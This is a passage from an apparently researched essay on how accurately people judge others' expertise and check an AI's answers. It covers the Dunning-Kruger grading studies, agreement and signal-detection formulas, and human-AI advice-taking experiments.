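chance = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

This gives about 73% for the strong graders and 62% for the weak ones, compared with 50% for guessing. The strong graders' marks were also closer to the true scores, off by about 1.8 questions per test, compared with about 3.5 for the weak graders.

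The regression objection doesn't apply to this result, because Kruger and Dunning didn't calculate graders' errors from the graders' own scores. But the sample was small, with 36 graders marking five tests each, and the difference between the correlations only just reached statistical significance. Comparing the top quarter with the bottom quarter also makes skill look more important than it would among people of average ability. The graders marked answers to the same 20 questions that had put them in the top or bottom group, so a lucky guess could count towards both their group placement and their grading accuracy.

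After grading, the students looked at their own tests again and re-estimated how they ranked among their classmates.

| Group | Estimated percentile before grading | After grading | True percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top quarter | 70 | 80 | 89 |
| Bottom quarter | 61 | 65 | 10 |

Only the top quarter's change was statistically significant. The weak students still thought they were above average after reading five tests that had, on average, about four more correct answers than their own. Dunning's 2011 chapter describes a similar result among medical students who watched videos of other students interviewing patients. The best students raised their self-ratings towards their supervisors' ratings, but the weakest didn't change theirs.

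Kruger and Dunning think the strong students had misjudged their classmates. The students knew roughly how many questions they had got right themselves, but assumed everyone else had found the test easy too. In later studies that Dunning summarises, top performers overestimated their peers' scores by an average of 26%. So skill helped people judge work they could see, but they still misjudged people whose work they hadn't seen.

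None of this proves that knowledge causes better judgement, since strong students may also be more careful. To test the cause directly, Kruger and Dunning gave 140 students ten logic puzzles, then gave a random half of the students a ten-minute lesson in solving such puzzles. All the students then marked each of their original answers right or wrong. Among students who had scored in the bottom quarter, those who took the lesson marked 9.3 of their ten answers correctly on average, compared with 3.5 for those who didn't.

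The lesson helped, but the improvement might be smaller on other tasks. Students in the bottom quarter had solved an average of only 0.3 of the ten puzzles. A student who learned that her method was wrong could correct her large overestimate by marking all ten answers wrong, and she would be almost perfectly accurate. She wouldn't need to find a few mistakes among mostly good answers, as people usually must when they check a competent partner's work.

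### Why weak judges miss excellence

Dunning (2015), in *On Identifying Human Capital*, describes the "flawed evaluator". Most people who judge expertise have gaps in their own, so they fail to recognise incompetence in themselves and genius in others. He argues that organisations therefore have trouble identifying their best experts and the best advice.

A simple calculation shows why weak judges might have more trouble with excellent work than with poor work. Suppose a grader marks a five-option test by comparing it with her own answers, and counts every disagreement as a mistake. She would get a share q of the questions right herself, and the student got a share t right. If their mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the four wrong options, then on average

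mark = qt + (1 − q)(1 − t)/4

The first term covers questions that both got right, and the second covers questions on which both chose the same wrong option. On a 20-question test, the formula gives these marks:

| Student's true score | Mark from a grader who would score 10 | Mark from a grader who would score 18 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 18 |
| 10 | 6.3 | 9.3 |
| 5 | 4.4 | 4.9 |

A grader always gives a perfect test the score she would get herself. The weaker grader takes ten marks off the best student but less than one off the worst, so she sees a gap of about six marks between them instead of the real 15. She recognizes that the worst student is bad but mistakes the best one for mediocre.

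Kruger and Dunning's weak graders did better than the formula predicts. Given their average score of 9.2, the scores they gave an average test should have been about six questions too low, but they were off by only 3.5. One likely reason is that people share misconceptions. When a grader and a student make the same mistake, the grader gives the student an unearned point, which offsets a point she wrongly took away elsewhere. Her total can then be nearly right even though she misjudged many individual answers.

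The formula also assumes that the grader trusts her own answers completely. If she knew she was weak, she could treat a disagreement as a sign that the student might be right. But on the dual-burden account, weak graders are the least likely to know that they are weak.

### Telling who knows more from a few words

Outside school, people often judge what someone knows by hearing them talk about a subject, and rarely from a completed test. Bower, Han and colleagues (2024), in *How experts and novices judge other people’s knowledgeability from language use*, studied how accurate such judgments are.

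The researchers first asked 100 people online to describe pictures on subjects such as basketball, cartoons and famous authors, and to answer 30 multiple-choice questions on each subject. Each person covered four subjects, two they chose and two picked at random. The descriptions were typically about seven words long. Another 160 people, the evaluators, then read two people's descriptions of the same pictures and chose the person they thought had scored higher on the questions. The evaluators also answered questions on the subjects, so the researchers could compare their knowledge with their judgement.

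Evaluators chose correctly 65% of the time when they saw one description from each person, and 74% of the time when they saw twelve. They couldn't be expected to reach 100%, because a 30-question test measures knowledge imperfectly. Bower and colleagues estimated that someone who knew how two people did on half the questions could predict who did better on the other half only 79% of the time. Strangers who read twelve short descriptions came close to that limit.

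More knowledgeable evaluators were slightly more accurate. The correlation between evaluators' own scores and their accuracy was 0.23, so knowledge accounted for about 5% of the variation in their accuracy.

To find out which cues evaluators used, the researchers had 21 raters count the specific details in each description and check whether they were true. "Stephen King, the writer of Jurassic Park" contains one true detail and one false one, since Michael Crichton wrote *Jurassic Park*. The number of details was a good cue, because people who scored above 90% gave about three times as many as people who scored below 50%. Evaluators at every level of knowledge favoured the person who gave more details.

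They differed in how they treated false details. Bower and colleagues fitted a statistical model in which each true detail adds 0.32 points to an evaluator's preference for a person (on a log-odds scale), and each false detail adds

0.32 − 0.36 × evaluator's own score

For an evaluator who scores 50%, a false detail adds 0.14 points, nearly half as much as a true one, but for an evaluator who scores 90%, a false detail adds almost nothing. Ignoring false details is close to the best policy, because when the researchers used the details to predict who had actually scored higher, a true one added 0.22 points and a false one subtracted only 0.04.

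Suppose one person gives five true details and another gives four true and four false ones. Based on the fitted numbers, the first person has a 59% chance of knowing more. An evaluator who scores 90% would choose the first person 58% of the time, but one who scores 50% would do so only 44% of the time, because the second person gave more details.

Such cases were rare in the experiment. Only about 14% of the details were false, so evaluators could usually do well by counting details without checking them. Bower and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment with as many false details as true ones. Knowledge would probably matter more then, because evaluators who couldn't spot the false details would often prefer the wrong person.

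### Judging someone from one rare fact

Judges who know little about a subject can also use what they know about other people. Dubourg and colleagues (2025), in *Using the Nested Structure of Knowledge to Infer What Others Know*, propose that knowledge is nested: people who know little about a subject mostly know the common facts, and people who know the rare facts usually know the common ones too. Someone who knows one rare fact therefore probably knows a lot more.

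The study tested this with 848 American adults, using 15-question quizzes on American history, the solar system and superheroes. Participants saw one question that a stranger had answered correctly, but not the answer, and predicted which of the other 14 the stranger had got right. After judging five strangers, participants took the quiz themselves.

Participants' predictions of a stranger's total score correlated with the stranger's actual score. Participants, including the 30% who did worst on the quiz, were also good at judging how hard the questions were. For example, a person can guess that few people know which planet spins clockwise without knowing that it's Venus.

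Averaging made the participants look more accurate than any one of them was. Their average difficulty ratings correlated 0.95 with the questions' true difficulty. But Mercier, Morin and colleagues reanalysed the data in *Who knows what?* and found that individual ratings followed true difficulty with a slope of 0.49, where perfect ratings would have a slope of 1.

Mercier and colleagues wanted to know how people get from one answer to an estimate of what someone knows. In their model, a stranger with knowledge θ faces a question of difficulty β, and

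chance of a right answer = Φ((θ − β)/ε)

where Φ is the bell-curve function from the previous section and ε allows for luck. The judge starts with a rough idea of how much people know. After seeing the stranger's result, she gives more weight to the levels of θ that made this result likely, as Bayes' rule requires.

The estimate rises much more when a stranger knows a rare fact than when they know a common one. With the values that best fit the participants' predictions, the model gives a stranger about a 50% chance of answering an average question correctly. That chance rises to about 86% if the stranger has correctly answered a question that only 18% of people would get right, but only to about 58% if 83% of people would get it right.

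The researchers compared this model with two simpler rules. The first assumes that the stranger knows at least enough to answer the observed question, and treats every higher level of knowledge as equally likely. The second places the stranger's knowledge slightly above the question's difficulty and predicts success on every question up to that level. The Bayesian model explained 90% of the variation in participants' average predictions, the first rule 59% and the second 43%. In a new experiment with 772 people, in which some strangers had answered the observed question incorrectly, the figures were 89%, 36% and 55%.

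A good fit doesn't prove that people do Bayesian calculations in their heads. In another experiment, 296 people chose which question to ask a stranger next to learn the most about what he knew. A simple rule of picking a harder question after a right answer and an easier one after a wrong answer fitted their choices about as well as the full model did. The work is a preprint that hasn't been peer reviewed, and it covers only trivia.

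The researchers in these experiments told participants whether each answer was right, so the results don't contradict the dual-burden account, which says that ignorant people can't judge this for themselves. In an ordinary conversation, someone who confidently but wrongly says that Neptune is the planet that spins clockwise might impress a listener who doesn't know the answer. Bower and colleagues' less knowledgeable evaluators made the same kind of mistake when they gave people credit for false details.

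### Judging colleagues in a group

Colleagues can watch each other work for months, so they should be able to judge each other more accurately than strangers can. *What Do Peer Evaluations Represent?* (2022) analysed 688 ratings that 130 biomedical engineering students in 21 project teams gave their teammates at the end of a semester. The ratings covered four skills, including problem-solving and collaboration.

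About 32% of the variation in ratings came from consensus, meaning that some students consistently received higher ratings than others. Another 20% came from some raters being more generous than others. The remaining half includes likes and dislikes between particular teammates, as well as carelessness. Three earlier studies of student teams had found less consensus, between 22% and 28%.

One colleague's rating is thus a poor guide even to what the team as a whole thinks. Averages are better. If five teammates rate each student independently, the share of variation that comes from consensus rises to

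0.32 / (0.32 + 0.68/5) ≈ 0.70

But teammates can agree on a rating and still be wrong. The study had no objective measure of skill, and the paper notes that teammates might all rate a cheerful person too highly. Averaging their ratings wouldn't remove a bias they all share. The ratings seem to reflect something besides charm, since conscientious students got higher ratings and extraverted ones didn't.

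Picking the best member of a group is harder than choosing the better of two people, because overrating any one of the others can be enough to get it wrong. Asking everyone's opinion may not help either. Dunning warns in a 2015 review that relying on the "wisdom of crowds" can mislead an organisation when too few people recognise the best idea.

Groups may also fail to act on differences in skill. Mahmoodi and colleagues (2015) are known for describing the equality bias, a tendency to give partners equal weight in joint decisions even when one is better than the other. How much this costs depends on how unequal the partners are. Suppose two colleagues estimate the price of a repair, with independent errors that are typically £100 for one and £200 for the other (measured as root-mean-square errors). The typical error of their simple average is

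½ √(100² + 200²) ≈ £112

This is worse than the better colleague would do alone. Giving her estimate 80% of the weight would reduce the error to £89. If the weaker colleague's typical error were only £150, the simple average would be off by £90, which is better than either colleague's own estimate. In general, a simple average beats the better estimator as long as the weaker one's errors are less than about 1.7 times as large.

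All this assumes that the pair knows who is better. Suppose they can pick out the better estimator only 65% of the time, as Bower and colleagues' evaluators did from a single description. The best policy is then to give 59% of the weight to the person who seems better, and the typical error is £110, barely better than £112. Equal weighting is therefore quite sensible for colleagues who can't tell which of them is better, even if it looks foolish to someone who knows both error rates. People who split the weight equally may be unable to judge each other's skill, or too polite to act on what they know.

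### Which judgements need task skill

People need task skill to decide whether a particular answer is right, unless they can look it up or see the result. They also need this skill to recognise excellent work, because a judge who relies on her own answers will mark down a better performer for disagreeing with her.

Comparing two people takes less skill. Someone who knows little about a subject can often tell who knows more by counting details or noticing a rare fact, as long as few of the claims are false or someone else has checked them. Skilled people can still guess badly about people whose work they haven't seen, and their skill can make the guess worse if they assume that what is easy for them is easy for everyone.

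A manager who knows no tax law could still identify her best clerk from a record of which replies were wrong, but someone who knows tax law would have to compile that record.

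## Checking an AI's output against one's own knowledge

A clerk who knows tax law can check an AI's answer by working out her own and comparing the two. What she can conclude from the comparison depends on how often she and the AI are each right and whether they tend to make the same mistakes.

### What agreement tells a judge

Take a yes/no question, such as whether a taxpayer can deduct an expense. Suppose the clerk gets a share p of these questions right, the AI gets a share q right, and their mistakes are independent. The four possible outcomes then have these chances:

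| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk right | pq | p(1 − q) |
| Clerk wrong | (1 − p)q | (1 − p)(1 − q) |

A yes/no question has only one wrong answer, so the clerk and the AI agree when both are right and also when both are wrong. They disagree when only one of them is right. Dividing the cases where the AI is right by all the cases of agreement, or of disagreement, gives

P(AI right | agree) = pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q))

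P(AI right | disagree) = (1 − p)q / ((1 − p)q + p(1 − q))

| Clerk's accuracy | AI's accuracy | Chance the AI is right if they agree | Chance the AI is right if they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | 86% | 73% |
| 90% | 80% | 97% | 31% |
| 60% | 97% | 98% | 96% |
| 90% | 97% | 99.7% | 78% |

If the AI is right 80% of the time, a clerk who is right 60% of the time should usually accept the AI's answer when they disagree, and a clerk who is right 90% of the time should usually keep her own. If the AI is right 97% of the time, both clerks should accept its answer.

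The rule is easier to see in odds:

odds that the AI is right after a disagreement = [q/(1 − q)] ÷ [p/(1 − p)]

An AI with 97% accuracy has odds of about 32 to 1 of being right, and a clerk with 90% accuracy has odds of 9 to 1. If she disagrees with the AI, its odds of being right fall by a factor of nine, to 3.6 to 1, or 78%. So if she has to pick one of the two answers and knows nothing else about the question, she should go with whichever of them is right more often.

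Someone who disagrees with an AI usually has more to go on than their two overall accuracy rates. A person who is right 90% of the time on average may be right 99% of the time about filing deadlines. If she disagrees about a deadline with an AI that is right 97% of the time, the chance that the AI is right falls to 25%. Skilled people can therefore still correct an AI that is better than they are overall, provided they know which topics they are that good at.

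A clerk who is less accurate than the AI can also be a good checker if she has time to look things up. Suppose she is right on 90% of questions and the AI is right on 97%. Over 100 questions, they will disagree on about 12, which include on average 2.7 of the AI's 3 mistakes. She can find those mistakes by looking up all 12 answers, but if she simply overrules the AI each time, she will fix 2.7 answers and change 9.7 right answers to wrong ones. A clerk who is right on only 60% of questions would have to look up about 41 to find 1.8 mistakes.

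Agreement is stronger evidence that an answer is right when there are many possible wrong answers. Suppose each question has five options and wrong answers fall evenly on the four incorrect ones. When the 60% clerk and the 80% AI agree, the AI is right 96% of the time, compared with 86% when there are only two options. When they disagree, the AI is right only 64% of the time, and both are wrong 12% of the time. Similarly, two people who calculate the same tax bill to the penny have good reason to believe it, but if their bills differ, both may be wrong.

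### When the judge and the AI make the same mistakes

People checking an AI's output often find the same questions hard as the AI does, or learned from the same outdated material. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) tested ChatGPT (running GPT-5.2), Meta AI and Perplexity on 60 problems in Indian contract law in early 2026. The systems got 80% to 100% right on basic topics such as offer and acceptance. On ten problems about a 2018 amendment and related developments, they got 70%, 50% and 60% right, respectively, and some of the errors came from applying the old law. A lawyer who trained before 2018 and hadn't kept up would probably agree with the answers based on the old law.

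To put shared mistakes into the calculation, let s be the extra share of questions that both get wrong, beyond what independence predicts:

both wrong = (1 − p)(1 − q) + s

If the clerk and the AI are as accurate overall as before, each extra shared mistake means one fewer case where only the clerk is wrong and one fewer where only the AI is wrong. It also adds a case where both are right. For the 90% clerk and the 80% AI, three extra shared mistakes in 100 questions have these effects:

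| | Independent mistakes | Three extra shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 72 | 75 |
| Only the clerk right | 18 | 15 |
| Only the AI right | 8 | 5 |
| Both wrong | 2 | 5 |
| Chance the AI is right if they agree | 97% | 94% |
| Chance the AI is right if they disagree | 31% | 25% |

The number of AI mistakes she misses rises from two to five, although she is just as skilled as before. When she disagrees with the AI, she is now slightly more likely to be right.

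A realistic estimate is that people and AI systems are both wrong in about three more cases per 100 than they would be if their errors were independent. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ten datasets, published between 2019 and 2024, in which people made yes/no decisions with and without AI advice. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrest. All the AI systems are now old: most were specialised classifiers, and the only chatbot was ChatGPT 3.5. The AI was right in 77% of cases. In 21% of all cases, people disagreed with the AI when it was right, and in 13% they disagreed when it was wrong. People were therefore right on about 73% of the cases the AI got right but only 57% of those it got wrong. Both were wrong in about 10% of cases, compared with the 7% expected if their errors were independent. The estimate is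 only a rough guide because pooling such different tasks could distort it.

A second person may miss the same error as the first. All 12 experts in *EduPanel*, the study of teaching videos, accepted a biology video that placed DNA replication in the wrong phase of cell division. The AI correctly flagged the error. One of the experts said they didn't know enough to judge the point.

People can also adopt an AI's mistakes after seeing its answer. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), written by the researchers themselves, describes an experiment in which 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses reviewed ten past intensive-care cases. They rated how worried they were about each patient, sometimes with an AI's prediction of whether the patient would need emergency attention. The most misleading predictions made their ratings 96% to 120% worse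 at separating emergencies from other cases. A drop of 100% would mean they couldn't separate the two at all, and a larger drop means they were more worried about the wrong patients. Some of the cases that were hard for the AI were easy for nurses working without it. They had the knowledge to catch these mistakes, and would have had a better chance of using it if they had committed to a rating before seeing the AI's.

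### Two reasons people use advice badly

Berger and colleagues separate two ways to go wrong when an AI disagrees with you. You may be unable to tell its good advice from its bad advice, or you may be too reluctant or too willing to take advice of any kind. They treat advice-taking as a signal-detection problem. The hit rate is how often people adopt the AI's answer when it disagrees with them and is right, and the false-alarm rate is how often they adopt it when it disagrees with them and is wrong. The share of final answers that are right is then

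accuracy = pq + p(1 − q)(1 − false-alarm rate) + (1 − p)q × hit rate

The three terms cover cases where the person and the AI were both right from the start, where the person correctly kept their own answer when the AI disagreed, and where the person correctly switched to the AI's answer. The model assumes that the person and the AI make mistakes independently and that nobody changes an answer the AI agrees with.

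Discrimination is d′, as in the section on measurement. Leniency is

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

where a positive c means that the person tends to reject advice, whatever its quality.

Across the ten datasets, people rejected most advice they disagreed with, whether it was right or wrong. On average, they adopted 34% of such advice when it was correct and rejected 80% when it was wrong. These averages imply a d′ of about 0.43, meaning people were poor at telling right advice from wrong, and a c of about 0.63, meaning they were strongly reluctant to change their minds.

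The same averages give an idea of which problem cost more. Out of 100 cases, people disagreed with the AI in about 34. Here is how many of those they would have got right under different policies:

| What people do when the AI disagrees | Right answers out of 34 |
|---|---|
| Always keep their own answer | 13 |
| What they actually did | 17.5 |
| Always take the AI's answer | 21 |
| Same discrimination, best possible leniency | 21.5 |

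Because people were reluctant to defer to the AI, they got about four fewer right answers in every 100 cases. To gain as much only by getting better at telling good advice from bad, they would have had to raise their d′ (a measure of that ability) from 0.43 to about 1.1, which is a large increase. On average, that ability helped them very little, and they would have gained most easily by deferring to the AI more often.

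Averages hide large differences between tasks. In the dataset on fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%, so people could have improved greatly by deferring more. In the dataset on book reviews, people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%, and people were already about as willing to take advice as to refuse it. They could have done much better only by getting better at telling good advice from bad. This fits the agreement formula, under which a judge who is much weaker than the AI should mostly defer, and telling good advice from bad matters most when the two are about equally good.

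Berger and colleagues recommend having a person and an AI answer separately, so that nobody has to judge the AI's advice. If the answers differ, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. This was about 4.5 percentage points more accurate overall than giving people advice, though it needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. The second person sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where the AI was right, and against it in 47% of those where it was wrong. On the averages above, that gives 21 right answers out of 34, the same as always taking the AI's answer. The tie-breaker keeps a human in charge of the decision, which may justify the extra work, but it is less clear that the method is more accurate than the AI alone.

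### Studies that measured skill

In five of the studies Berger and colleagues used, the same people had worked with and without advice, so the researchers could sort them into thirds by their unaided accuracy. The best performers were still the most accurate with AI advice. But the researchers found no systematic differences between high and low performers in discrimination or leniency.

This result is weaker evidence than it seems against the idea that skilled people are better judges of AI. The measure counts only cases in which the person and the AI disagreed, so it leaves out most of what skill should do, which is to lead people to disagree with the AI when it is wrong. If errors are independent, a person who is right 90% of the time disagrees with 90% of the AI's mistakes, compared with 60% for a person who is right 60% of the time. The sorting by skill was also noisy, since the dermatologists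 in one of these studies had diagnosed only 15 images each without help.

The result shows that people weren't adjusting their behaviour to their own ability. Weak performers had much more reason to defer than strong ones, so their c should have been visibly lower.

Competitive quiz players seem to use AI much better. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) reports on two tournaments, apparently held in 2025, in which 23 experienced players formed nine teams and worked with 16 AI agents built on models such as GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3. On one type of question, each team gave its own answer, saw the answers and explanations of two agents, and then gave a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 42.6% of the time, a randomly chosen agent's answers 59.2%, and the teams' final answers 81.4%.

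By the researchers' count, teams failed to adopt a correct AI answer in 3.7% of the cases where it could have helped, and gave up a correct answer of their own for a wrong one in 1.5%. Both rates are much lower than those from the older datasets. The players were motivated and could talk to each other. The question writers had also tried to make people and AI fail on different questions, which makes checking much easier. A tax office can't assume that its AI will fail mostly on questions its clerks find easy.

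The teams that used AI best were middling at answering questions. Some strong teams ignored too much correct advice from the AI, and some weak teams accepted too much wrong advice. Gor and colleagues conclude that a team's skill at answering questions does not predict its skill at using AI, but with only nine teams, they could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

The players did worst when one agent shared their mistake. When the other agent had the right answer, the team still missed it about 60% of the time. The researchers call this confirmation bias. But on questions with many possible answers, agreement is normally very good evidence that an answer is right, so someone who sensibly trusts it will look biased if you examine only the cases where it led to a wrong answer.

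### Studies that used job titles and seniority

Most research on expert judges of AI didn't test how good the experts were. The teaching-video experts in *EduPanel*, for example, all had at least an undergraduate degree and some teaching experience. They saw ratings from an AI running on Gemini 3 Flash, 34 of which the researchers had changed. The researchers excluded eight of these as invalid tests and analysed the other 26. The experts' instructions warned them to verify, but nobody told them that some ratings were fake.

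The experts clearly disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and with 10% of the AI's correct ratings. They caught 55% of errors four points off on the five-point scale but only 29% of those two points off. They caught 51% of the cases of undeserved praise and 40% of the cases of undeserved criticism. The 44% and 10% rates give a d′ of about 1.1, which can't be compared directly with the 0.43 above because that figure covers only disagreements.

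The result is weak evidence on whether knowledge helps. The study had no group of novices for comparison, and the researchers deliberately left out errors that required knowledge from outside the video. An attentive amateur might have caught just as many errors. The experts also disagreed a lot before they saw the AI's ratings, so many of them were checking against an uncertain standard. Even when they spotted an error, they seldom changed their own ratings.

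*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of specialists and has the most discouraging results. Between June and September 2023, the researchers asked 223 dermatologists to rate 24 skin images as benign or malignant, then showed them advice and let them revise their ratings. The researchers set the advice themselves instead of using a real AI, made it correct for 19 of the 24 images, and told participants that the system was 80% accurate.

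When the dermatologists were wrong and the AI's advice was right, they switched to the right answer 10.04% of the time (relative AI reliance). When they were right and the advice was wrong, they kept their answer 85.6% of the time (relative self-reliance) and gave it up the other 14.4%. The two reliance measures add up to about 96%, slightly below the 100% that random switching would give.

The scoring may be too harsh on the participants. They answered on a scale from 0 to 100, and anything near the middle counted as wrong. Someone who moved from 65 to 58 after bad advice lost a correct answer, but someone who moved from 20 to 50 after good advice didn't gain one. Measured by distance along the scale, participants moved slightly further towards correct advice than towards incorrect advice. The difference was very small, and the advice raised accuracy by only about one percentage point, from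 roughly 64% to 65%. Anyone who had copied the advice every time would have scored 79%.

Dermatologists with more years of experience trusted the AI less and relied on it less, although they were barely better at the task. Those with more than five years of experience were right 64.1% of the time without help, compared with 63.5% for the rest.

Gaube and colleagues' X-ray experiment also compared radiologists with other physicians, without testing skill separately. The radiologists were better at recognising wrong advice, but it harmed both groups' diagnoses about equally. The AI Frontiers article says that years of experience don't reliably predict who will recover from an AI's mistakes, but its sample can't do much to settle this because it had only a dozen licensed nurses.

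*Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared experts and novices directly, but on a very small scale. Users of a business software platform took timed tests about it with help from an assistant that ran mostly on GPT-4o. The researchers dropped three experts who never consulted the assistant, which left four experts, four intermediate users and five novices. They grouped participants by job role and experience with the platform, and did not test skill separately. On questions where participants used the standard assistant, experts answered 68% correctly and novices 49%.

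Li and colleagues report that experts mostly used the assistant to confirm what they already thought, and noticed and ignored its made-up answers more often than non-experts did. This fits the idea that knowledge helps people check, but Li and colleagues give no counts for this behavior, and the experts' higher scores could simply mean that they knew more of the answers.

John and colleagues also surveyed 380 law students in India about how often they verified AI-generated citations. Those who had come across several fabricated cases rated their checking at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for those who had found none. The researchers suggest that students start checking after a bad experience, but it could also be the other way round, since students who check more will find more fabrications. John and colleagues didn't test whether anyone could spot a fake citation, and didn't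 measure legal skill.

The most striking evidence that people benefit from being good at judging AI came from an unreliable paper. In late 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at MIT, published *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, which claimed to follow about a thousand materials scientists as their company introduced an AI tool. According to the paper, the best scientists gained far more than the rest because they could tell which of the AI's suggestions were worth testing. In May 2025 MIT announced, in *Assuring an accurate research record*, that it had no confidence in the origin, reliability or validity of the data, or in the truth of the research, and that it wanted the paper withdrawn. The finding still appears in older articles and talks, but neither it nor any argument that depends on it is reliable.

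### Why experts discount good advice

Skilled people may notice more of an AI's mistakes and still make worse decisions if they also reject more of its correct answers. In *Algorithm-Augmented Work and Domain Experience* (2022), Allen and Choudhury argue that experience makes workers better at spotting bad recommendations (ability) but less willing to follow good ones (aversion). They expected ability to grow quickly at first and then level off, with aversion becoming more common among the most experienced. If so, people with moderate experience should benefit most.

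Allen and Choudhury tested this with IT support workers who solved problems both by hand and with an algorithmic tool that predates today's chatbots. Only workers with moderate experience did significantly better with the tool. This matches the result for the middling quiz teams, but Allen and Choudhury measured workers' experience in the field, which isn't the same as skill, as the dermatologists' results show.

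The agreement table shows how much accuracy people can lose through aversion to AI. Suppose an AI is right 97% of the time. An expert clerk who is right 90% of the time and always overrules the AI when they disagree stays at 90%, while a novice who accepts everything it says reaches 97%. The novice gets better results even though the expert is better, by any measure of discrimination, at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones.

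Some of what looks like arrogance in people who reject an AI's advice may be fatigue from checking it. Wolczynski and colleagues describe a field study of hospital radiologists in which two of three departments stopped using the AI's findings because reconciling them with their own was too burdensome. In their own experiment on financial decisions, they tried an AI that gave no advice on some of the decisions. People who considered themselves experts then accepted more of the advice they did receive, while others tended to accept less. The AI chose which decisions to skip at random, so its advice was no better than before. Self-declared experts seem to have wanted fewer interruptions, which suggests that their resistance isn't only a judgement about quality.

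In another part of the quiz tournament, teams could mute an agent to stop it from answering for them. Muting raised the scores of eight of the nine teams. The ninth, a strong team, made a similar mistake before seeing the AI's answers. It muted its agents too aggressively and lost points the agents would have won.

### When checking isn't worth the effort

People who know enough to catch an AI's mistakes will still miss them if they stop checking. Suppose the clerk who is right 90% of the time needs five minutes to work out her own answer. If the AI is right 80% of the time, she finds 18 mistakes in 100 checks, which take a little over eight hours, or one mistake every 28 minutes. If the AI is right 97% of the time, she finds 2.7 mistakes in the same time, or one every three hours. Unless a mistake would be very serious, she would be right to check less. But she may also stop checking the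 few questions where a mistake would be serious.

Fabrizio Dell'Acqua of Harvard Business School called this "falling asleep at the wheel". HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* summarises an experiment from his 2022 working paper. He asked 181 professional recruiters to each review 44 CVs for a software job. Some worked alone, and others used a tool that recommended whom to interview, with an accuracy of about 75%, 85% or 99%. According to the summary, recruiters with the 75% tool spent more time on each application and outperformed those with the 85% tool.

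The claim that recruiters performed better with the worse AI tool is much weaker than it sounds. In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins (2024) works out from his reading of the paper's results that recruiters were right 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the worse tool and 74.4% with the better one, so the two groups with AI did about equally well. The advantage for the group with the worse tool appeared when the measure took into account how confident recruiters were in each decision, and it only just reached statistical significance. Collins also points out that the descriptions the two groups read of their tools differed in wording as well as in the accuracy figure, so the cause of any difference is unknown. He finds the results on time and effort more believable.

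Contrary to the usual lesson, Collins argues that recruiters with the 85% tool relied on it too little. They would have been right 85% of the time if they had accepted every recommendation, and they lost about ten percentage points by intervening. He has a point on this task, where the recruiters added nothing that the tool lacked. His argument wouldn't apply to a clerk who can identify the AI's mistakes about filing deadlines, because accepting every answer would leave those mistakes uncorrected.

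### Skilled in one field, confident in the next

Experts may also check work outside their expertise. In *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems*, Mars (2026) argues that they sometimes do this worse than novices. When a problem looks familiar but works differently underneath, experience leads experts to a quick, confident and wrong answer, while novices feel unsure and are more careful. Shared vocabulary and slow feedback make this error more likely, the latter because experts don't find out that they were wrong.

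The agreement formula shows how much such a mistake would lower accuracy. Suppose the clerk is right 90% of the time on income tax but only 60% of the time on pensions, which use many of the same words. She has learned to overrule an AI that is right 80% of the time whenever they disagree. This is the right choice on income tax, where the AI is right in only 31% of their disagreements, but on pensions it is right in 73% of them. If she keeps overruling it there, the office's accuracy on pensions falls from 80% to 60%, while the experience feels the same to her.

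Mars offers a theory and no new data. The biology video fooled all 12 teaching experts, which shows that expertise can fail to carry over to another subject, but not that the experts did worse than novices would have. To test that, researchers would need to give the same AI answers about pensions to income-tax specialists and to people who know neither subject.

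## Judging an AI by its confidence, fluency and explanations

Someone who can't check an AI's answer has to guess its quality from things like how confident it sounds, how long it is, how smoothly it reads and what reasons it gives. People judge each other by similar signs, such as how many details someone mentions.

A sign helps only if it is more common on right answers than on wrong ones. Suppose an AI gets 80 of 100 drafts right, and writes "certainly" in 90% of the right drafts and 45% of the wrong ones. The word then appears in 72 right drafts and 9 wrong ones, so a draft that contains it has an 89% chance of being right. A draft without it has only a 42% chance. In odds,

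odds after seeing the sign = odds before × (share of right answers with the sign / share of wrong answers with the sign)

which here is 4 × 2, or 8 to 1. If the AI writes "certainly" in 90% of its wrong drafts too, the fraction is 1, and the word tells the clerk nothing, however reassuring she finds it. She usually knows neither share, and can't estimate them unless she later finds out which drafts were right.

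### What people learn from an explanation

A language model's internal probabilities separate its right answers from its wrong ones fairly well. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how much of that information people get from the text alone.

The researchers used three models that are now old. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 each answered 350 multiple-choice questions on ten subjects, including high-school physics and world history, and GPT-4o mini answered 336 trivia questions. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers measured a model's internal confidence as the probability it gave to the letter it chose. For trivia, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true".

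In the first experiment, 122 people in the United States each read the model's answers and explanations for 40 questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right. They never saw the model's internal probabilities. The researchers calculated the AUC for both the models and the participants, which is the chance of giving a right answer more confidence than a wrong one.

| Model | AUC of the model's internal confidence | AUC of people's confidence | Discrimination gap |
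|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.19 |

Since guessing gives 0.5, people learned very little from the explanations about which answers to doubt.

People's confidence also matched the share of right answers much less closely than the models' internal confidence did (a calibration gap). With GPT-3.5, people's confidence was off by about 29 percentage points on average. On the multiple-choice questions, most of this error came from overestimating the AI.

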